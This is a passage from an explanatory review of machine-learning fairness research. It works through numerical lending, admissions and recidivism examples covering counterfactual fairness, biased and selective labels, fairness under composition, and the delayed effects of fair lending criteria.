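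They compare sex to religion. Believing in the resurrection and attending Sunday Mass are part of what being Catholic means, not effects of some separate property. An individual Catholic can skip Mass, but if all Catholics attended synagogue on Saturdays instead, "Catholic" would no longer mean the same thing. Likewise, they think the association between men and mathematics is part of what sex means in our society, so imagining a world where men and women apply to mathematics departments equally often changes the category whose "direct effect" we wanted to measure.

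Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also ask why discrimination by sex is worse than rejecting people with attached earlobes. Rejecting someone for their earlobes is irrational and perhaps mean, but sex has a social meaning that earlobes lack, partly because it shapes people's careers and choices. A causal diagram puts those effects in separate boxes from sex, as if discrimination by sex would be morally the same without them. The two would instead draw diagrams of what makes up a category, and then debate which ways of acting on it are wrong.

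Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument is strongest against path-specific definitions, which depend on separating sex from its effects. For example, it casts doubt on treating choice of department as a resolving variable at Berkeley. It is weaker against narrower questions, such as whether an employer would call back the same applicant under a different name. They object to most interpretations of such experiments too, but we can identify that an employer responds differently to the two names without isolating sex or race from everything else. They acknowledge that their alternative leaves the moral question open, and it also does not give a lender a rule for approving loans.

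*Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* (2025) also argues against starting from the protected attribute. It proposes modeling people's social environment explicitly, because no list of one person's features can capture it.

### When causal fairness means a lottery

Even with a correct causal model, the definitions can be very restrictive. In the wealth example, let h and l be the chances that Blue high and low scorers get a loan, and h′ and l′ the chances for Green ones. Suppose being Blue never makes anyone poorer. Blue low scorers would also score low if they were Green, so l = l′. Half of Green low scorers would score high if they were Blue, so l′ = (h + l)/2, and therefore h = l. Green high scorers would also score high if they were Blue, so h′ = h, and everyone has the same chance of a loan. The other two assumptions in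 the table give the same result.

Nilforoshan and colleagues prove a general version. Under counterfactual fairness, the chance of approval for the applicant with the best chance must equal the average chance of the people this applicant might have been in the other group. An average can equal the maximum only if everyone included in it has the maximum. So if any applicant could have had any score in the other group, everyone must have the same chance. If the college also used a feature that race doesn't affect, such as age in their example, it could admit people by age but still not by test score.

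The insurer avoided this because race changed every driver's taste for red cars by exactly 2 points, so the insurer could subtract the effect. Nilforoshan and colleagues recognize this exception but expect real effects to vary from person to person.

A lottery is also bad for the group it is meant to help. If the lender made 800 loans by lottery, about 400 would go to Green applicants, and 352 of the 800 would be repaid. The earlier policy of approving 40% of each group, starting with high scorers, also makes 400 loans to Green applicants, but 520 loans are repaid in all. The lender could then move one loan from a Blue high scorer to a Green low scorer, which would give Green applicants more loans than the lottery and still leave more loans repaid.

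Nilforoshan and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with 100,000 college applicants. For each causal definition they tested, another policy produced more graduates and more students from the disadvantaged group than the one that satisfied the definition. They proved that such a policy exists for almost every distribution of applicants under path-specific fairness, including counterfactual fairness, and under a causal version of equalized odds. The causal version compares people by what would happen if the college admitted them. The lending example similarly includes whether refused applicants would repay.

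Their least demanding definition, counterfactual predictive parity, can sometimes be met without such a loss. It requires that the share of rejected applicants who would have succeeded be the same in each group. The lender's usual policy meets it because 20% of rejected applicants in each group would repay.

These results are a serious objection for anyone who cares only about how many students graduate and how diverse they are. Someone who thinks it is wrong in itself to let past disadvantage affect a decision could accept fewer graduates and less diversity. But that person would have to defend the lottery to Green applicants, and it is hard to see what those applicants gain from it.

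*Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) stresses that predictions differ from decisions. Silva, one of the researchers who proposed counterfactual fairness, suggests that a college could use fair predictions and then add other aims, such as a minimum intake from a particular background. Silva also considers the concern that a loan may not help a disadvantaged business owner if customers' prejudice still makes the business more likely to fail. Silva proposes sharing the risk through public or charitable funds, or tax incentives for banks, so that the borrower doesn't bear all of it.

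### Is it just statistical parity?

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that counterfactual fairness adds little to statistical parity. They prove that a counterfactually fair predictor satisfies statistical parity if the background factors are independent of the protected attribute. They also argue that a trivial modification makes any predictor with parity counterfactually fair. They define the predictor's output as the person's background factor. Parity makes this factor independent of group, and a prediction that repeats it doesn't change when the group changes.

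Silva accepts the first result for the simplest kind of causal model, but not in general, and notes that path-specific versions have no simple link to parity. Silva rejects the second because calling a number a "background factor" doesn't make it a cause. For example, the 40% policy satisfies parity and approves every Green high scorer, but only two-thirds of Blue high scorers and no Blue low scorers. Under any of the three assumptions about wealth, a Green high scorer would therefore have had at most a two-thirds chance of approval if they had been Blue. To call the policy counterfactually fair, we would have to treat "gets approved" as a fixed trait that people keep when their group changes.

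Silva's counterexample measures each person's score in standard deviations from their group's average. Predictions then have the same distribution in both groups. But a person who is one standard deviation above average in one group might not have been that far above average in the other. If the correlation between a person's two possible scores is 0.5, we should expect them to be only half a standard deviation above the other group's average. Parity implies counterfactual fairness only under strong causal assumptions, such as that everyone would keep the same relative position in the other group.

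Rosenblatt and Witter accept that parity can fail to imply counterfactual fairness under a given causal model, a result they credit to Nilforoshan and colleagues. Their claim is about a designer who is free to choose the model, and it is more useful as a warning about such designers than as a proof that the definitions are equivalent. They also report that two simple methods for achieving parity outperformed three existing methods for counterfactual fairness on fairness, accuracy and speed across several datasets. Silva objects that a method's failure under a wrong causal model does not show that the definition is flawed.

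*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that, if no hidden factor affects both sex and the other variables, a counterfactually fair admissions process must admit men and women at equal rates. Under that assumption, the gap between the 44% admission rate for men and the 35% rate for women shows that Berkeley's process was not counterfactually fair in the original sense, even if every department treated its applicants equally.

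## Biased labels, combined decisions and later effects

Even with a correct causal diagram, an auditor usually compares one lender's decisions with one recorded outcome, as of the day the lender makes them. Most statistical and individual definitions rely on the same comparison. They assume that the record is correct, that each decision can sensibly be judged separately, and that nothing important happens afterwards.

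### Arrests in place of crimes

A court wants to know who will commit another crime, but it has data only on whom the police arrest. Chouldechova and Roth note that arrest data, especially for drug crimes, are probably skewed towards minorities whom the police watch more closely. Both sides in the COMPAS dispute relied on arrest data.

Suppose a court sees 1,000 defendants from each of two districts, North and South, and 400 from each reoffend. Police patrol North more heavily, so they catch 300 of its reoffenders but only 200 of South's, and they never arrest an innocent person. A risk tool labels 80% of the reoffenders in each district high-risk, whether or not the police catch them, along with some people who do not reoffend.

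| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested reoffenders labelled high-risk | 240 of 300 | 160 of 200 |
| Uncaught reoffenders labelled high-risk | 80 of 100 | 160 of 200 |
| Non-reoffenders labelled high-risk | 102 of 600 | 48 of 600 |
| True positive rate, judged by arrests | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate, judged by arrests | 26% | 26% |
| True positive rate, judged by crimes | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate, judged by crimes | 17% | 8% |

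The tool satisfies equalized odds when reoffending is measured by arrests. But among people who don't reoffend, those from North are more than twice as likely as those from South to get a high-risk label. This is because a reoffender who is labeled high-risk but never caught is recorded as a false positive. South has more of these reoffenders, so when the recorded rates are equal, fewer of its recorded false positives are real.

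The opposite mistake is also possible. If the tool labelled 10% of non-reoffenders high-risk in each district, it would satisfy equalized odds. But the false positive rates calculated from the record would be 20% in North and 27.5% in South, so the tool would look biased against South.

Individual definitions have the same problem if they measure similarity or merit by arrests. If two defendants each had a 40% chance of reoffending, the one in North would have a 30% chance of arrest and the one in South a 20% chance. A metric based on arrest risk would put them 0.1 apart, so the court could make the North defendant's chance of detention ten percentage points higher. Meritocratic fairness would let the court favor the South defendant every time.

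The court could correct the record by dividing North's arrests by 0.75 and South's by 0.5, which gives 400 reoffenders in each. But the arrest data would be the same if only 300 people in North and 200 in South had reoffended and the police had caught them all. Chouldechova and Roth say that such corrections generally require either knowing how the measurement is biased or making a judgment about what unbiased data would look like. Binns's two worldviews are such judgments.

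The bias can also grow. If the police use arrests to decide where to patrol, they will send more officers to North and make still more arrests there. Chouldechova and Roth describe research in which adding crimes reported by the community weakened this feedback.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

The lender in the example also has the problem of selective labels, since its repayment records cover the 800 borrowers but none of the 1,200 applicants it refused. Everyone in those records got a loan, so the true and false positive rates calculated from them are both 100% in each group, and the lender seems to satisfy equalized odds. Across all applicants, the true positive rates are 85.7% in Blue and 50% in Green.

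An auditor who also knows how many people the lender refused can at least calculate a range for each group's true positive rate. Blue's is between 54.5%, if all 400 refused applicants would have repaid, and 100%, if none would have. Green's is between 16.7% and 100%. The ranges overlap, so the auditor can't tell which group has the higher rate. Predictive parity is easier to check because it concerns only people who got loans.

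If the lender approved 100 randomly chosen Green low scorers to estimate their repayment rate, about 80 would default, and the estimate would still be accurate only to within about eight percentage points.

### Fair parts, unfair whole

People often apply to several lenders or colleges, and may need only one to say yes. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, show that a system can be unfair even if every decision-maker in it is fair.

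Their example for metric fairness has two applicants who are 0.49 apart under the metric. A college that admits them with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.01 just satisfies the condition. If both also apply to a second college with the same probabilities, their chances of getting in somewhere are 75% and about 2%. The difference is now 73 percentage points, far more than the metric allows. In general, if two people have chances p and q at each of two colleges, their chances of at least one acceptance differ by

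|p − q| × (2 − p − q)

so the gap grows whenever p and q add up to less than 1.

The lender's best rule under metric fairness approves 60% of high scorers and no low scorers. If two lenders use this rule, a high scorer's chance of at least one loan is 84% and a low scorer's is still zero, so the combined gap exceeds the limit of 0.6. To stay within the limit, each lender would have to cut its approval rate for high scorers to about 37%, which it would know to do only if it knew about the other.

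Dwork and Ilvento prove that this problem can't arise if every decision-maker is fair on its own and gives everyone at least a 50% chance. But few lenders or selective colleges could promise that. Unfairness can also come from the number of applications. If two identical students each have a 50% chance at any college, and one applies to one college while the other applies to two, their chances of getting in somewhere are 50% and 75%.

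For group criteria, Dwork and Ilvento compare equally qualified people from two groups. If we treat these as applicants who would repay, the criterion is equal opportunity. In one group, everyone has a 75% chance of a loan. In the other, half are certain to get one and half have a 50% chance, so the average is also 75%. After a second lender decides independently with the same chances, 93.75% of the first group have at least one loan, compared with 87.5% of the second.

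Each lender satisfies equal opportunity on its own, but the two together violate it, even though no two people's chances are further apart than before. People with a 50% chance of a loan from each lender now have a 75% chance of getting at least one, which is closer to everyone else's chance. Dwork and Ilvento regard this failure as a technicality, because avoiding it would mean ignoring useful differences within the second group.

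Competition between tasks can do more serious harm. Suppose a website has room for one advertisement, and a seller of household goods outbids an employer whenever both bid. The employer bids for two equally qualified people with probability 0.5 each. The seller bids for the first with probability 0.8 and for the second with probability 0.2, because the first is a more likely customer. Each advertiser may be treating similar people similarly for its own purposes, but the first person sees the job advertisement 10% of the time and the second sees it 40%.

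One solution is for the website to choose an advertiser at random before either bids. If it tosses a fair coin, each person sees the job advertisement 25% of the time. The drawback is that the space is empty more often.

The employer can make the problem worse by trying to correct it alone. If the seller targets new mothers, fewer women than men will see the job. The employer can bid more for women until women and men see the job at the same average rate, but the extra advertisements will go to women who are not mothers. The methods for protecting subgroups may not help, because the employer may not know who is a parent, and the law may forbid it to ask.

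Chouldechova and Roth point to a case that is easier to analyze, in which a job applicant has to pass every stage of a hiring process and the employer can calculate the overall result from the stages. If one group's pass rate is 90% of the other's at each of three stages, its overall rate is 0.9³, or about 73%, of the other's. Each stage satisfies the four-fifths rule, but the whole process fails it.

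### When a loan changes the next score

A loan also affects the borrower's future. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, study this with a one-step model. Repaying a loan raises the borrower's credit score by u points, defaulting lowers it by v points, and a refusal has no effect. If a borrower's chance of repaying is s, the expected change is

su − (1 − s)v

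The effect on a group is the average change in score over all its members, including those who get no loan. In the simulations, repaying a loan raises a person's score by 75 points (u) and defaulting lowers it by 150 (v), so a loan raises their expected score only if their chance of repaying is above two-thirds.

With those values, a loan in the lending example raises a high scorer's credit score by 30 points on average and lowers a low scorer's by 105. The effect on Green depends on how the lender satisfies each criterion:

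| Policy | Green high scorers approved | Green low scorers approved | Average change in Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual cutoff | 200 | 0 | +6 |
| Statistical parity at 40% | 200 | 200 | −15 |
| Equal opportunity at 50% | 200 | 0 | +6 |
| Equal opportunity at 85.7% | 200 | 571 | −54 |

A profit-seeking lender's choice of version depends partly on the groups' sizes. Suppose a default costs 2.5 times what a repaid loan earns. If the groups are the same size, the lender satisfies either criterion by refusing Blue high scorers, and Green still gains 6 points. If Blue were ten times as large as Green, refusing so many good Blue applicants would cost too much under statistical parity, so the lender would instead raise Green's approval rate to 60%, and Green's average score would fall by 36 points. Under equal opportunity, the lender would still refuse Blue applicants until Blue was about 14 times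 as large as Green, and beyond that it would choose the policy in the last row of the table.

Liu and colleagues prove that both criteria can cause this kind of harm when the disadvantaged group is small enough. Neither criterion is always safer than the other. Equal opportunity can reduce lending to the disadvantaged group if that group already had the higher true positive rate.

Both criteria can also help borrowers, because banks are usually more cautious than is best for them. If a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, the bank refuses anyone whose chance of repaying is below 80%. But a loan would raise the score of someone with a 75% chance by about 19 points on average. A criterion that makes the bank lend to such people improves the group's average score, and the gains start to shrink only when the bank lends to people whose chance of repaying is below two-thirds.

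Liu and colleagues tested this on the Black and white people in the 2003 credit score data that Hardt and colleagues used. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, statistical parity lowered the average score of Black people, while equal opportunity had about the same effect as maximizing profit. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, neither criterion lowered that average.

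These results depend on the bank measuring scores correctly. If it underestimates the disadvantaged group's scores, it lends that group too little to begin with, and the criteria cause harm in fewer cases. A biased record can therefore strengthen the case for a group criterion.

### Aiming at the outcome

Liu and colleagues suggest a more direct approach for a lender that can predict the effects of its loans. The lender would raise the disadvantaged group's average score as much as possible without giving up more than a fixed amount of profit. This avoids harmful loans but doesn't compare the groups. In the lending example, the lender would still approve all of Green's high scorers and none of its low scorers.

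Other definitions compare people's welfare after the decisions. A lender might try to increase total wealth, increase the wealth of the poorer group, or reduce the gap between groups. Palit, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Eutopia*, tested all three in a simulation with 12,000 men and 12,000 women. Repaid loans increase the borrower's wealth, approvals encourage a group to keep applying, and the lender never learns whether people it refused would have repaid. These are the results for a lender that anticipates how applicants will respond:

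| Aim besides profit | Final wealth gap | Profit (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,181 | 7.5 |
| Equal true positive rates | 1,087 | 7.4 |
| Equal wealth | 47 | 4.9 |
| Highest total wealth | 1,956 | 4.7 |
| Highest wealth for the poorer group | 3,082 | 1.3 |

Equal opportunity barely reduced the wealth gap. The lender satisfied it early and then went back to maximizing profit, while women gradually stopped applying. Aiming for equal wealth almost closed the gap, but partly because Palit and colleagues judged the lender on the same quantity it was trying to equalize. The other two welfare aims left larger gaps than pure profit-seeking, so measuring outcomes is not enough on its own.

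A fairer policy can also benefit the lender. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, consider applicants at the cutoff, whose loans earn nothing on average. Those who repay come back as profitable customers, and the lender can later refuse many of those who default. In one simulation with the 2003 data, the lender did best in the next round when it had used a cutoff of about 580 for Black applicants instead of 655. However, this comparison leaves out what the lender loses on the extra loans in the first round.

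Valdrighi and colleagues also warn against judging such a policy by the lender's accuracy. In their simulation, defaults lowered scores and nothing raised them. Extra loans made Black applicants less qualified, so the lender was more often right to refuse them the next time, and its accuracy improved.

As of late 2026, the evidence for these alternatives comes from theory and simulation. Palit and colleagues explain that existing credit datasets reflect a single lending policy, so the data can't show how people would respond to another. They consider a live experiment unethical and incompatible with fair-lending regulations, because it would use rules that the researchers expect to harm people. Work on combining the problems continues, for example in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026). *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) finds that a short-term requirement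 called "benefit fairness" need not conflict with long-term fairness.

Chouldechova and Roth cautioned in 2018 that the predictions of most such models are "brittle", meaning they depend heavily on the modelling assumptions. They repeated the warning in *A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020). The models also tend to leave out slower effects. For example, if a college lowers its admission standard for a group, more of the next generation will have college-educated parents, and more students may think it worthwhile to prepare.

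The newer simulations have the same weakness. Palit and colleagues found that a lender interested only in profit did about as much long-term harm as one using equal opportunity, whereas D'Amour and colleagues, in an earlier simulation, found harm only from equal opportunity. The assumed effect of a default matters just as much. If a default lowered a score by 50 points instead of 150, statistical parity at 40% would raise Green's average score by 5 points instead of lowering it by 15. In Palit and colleagues' simulation, a default costs the borrower nothing, so extra loans can never make a borrower poorer.
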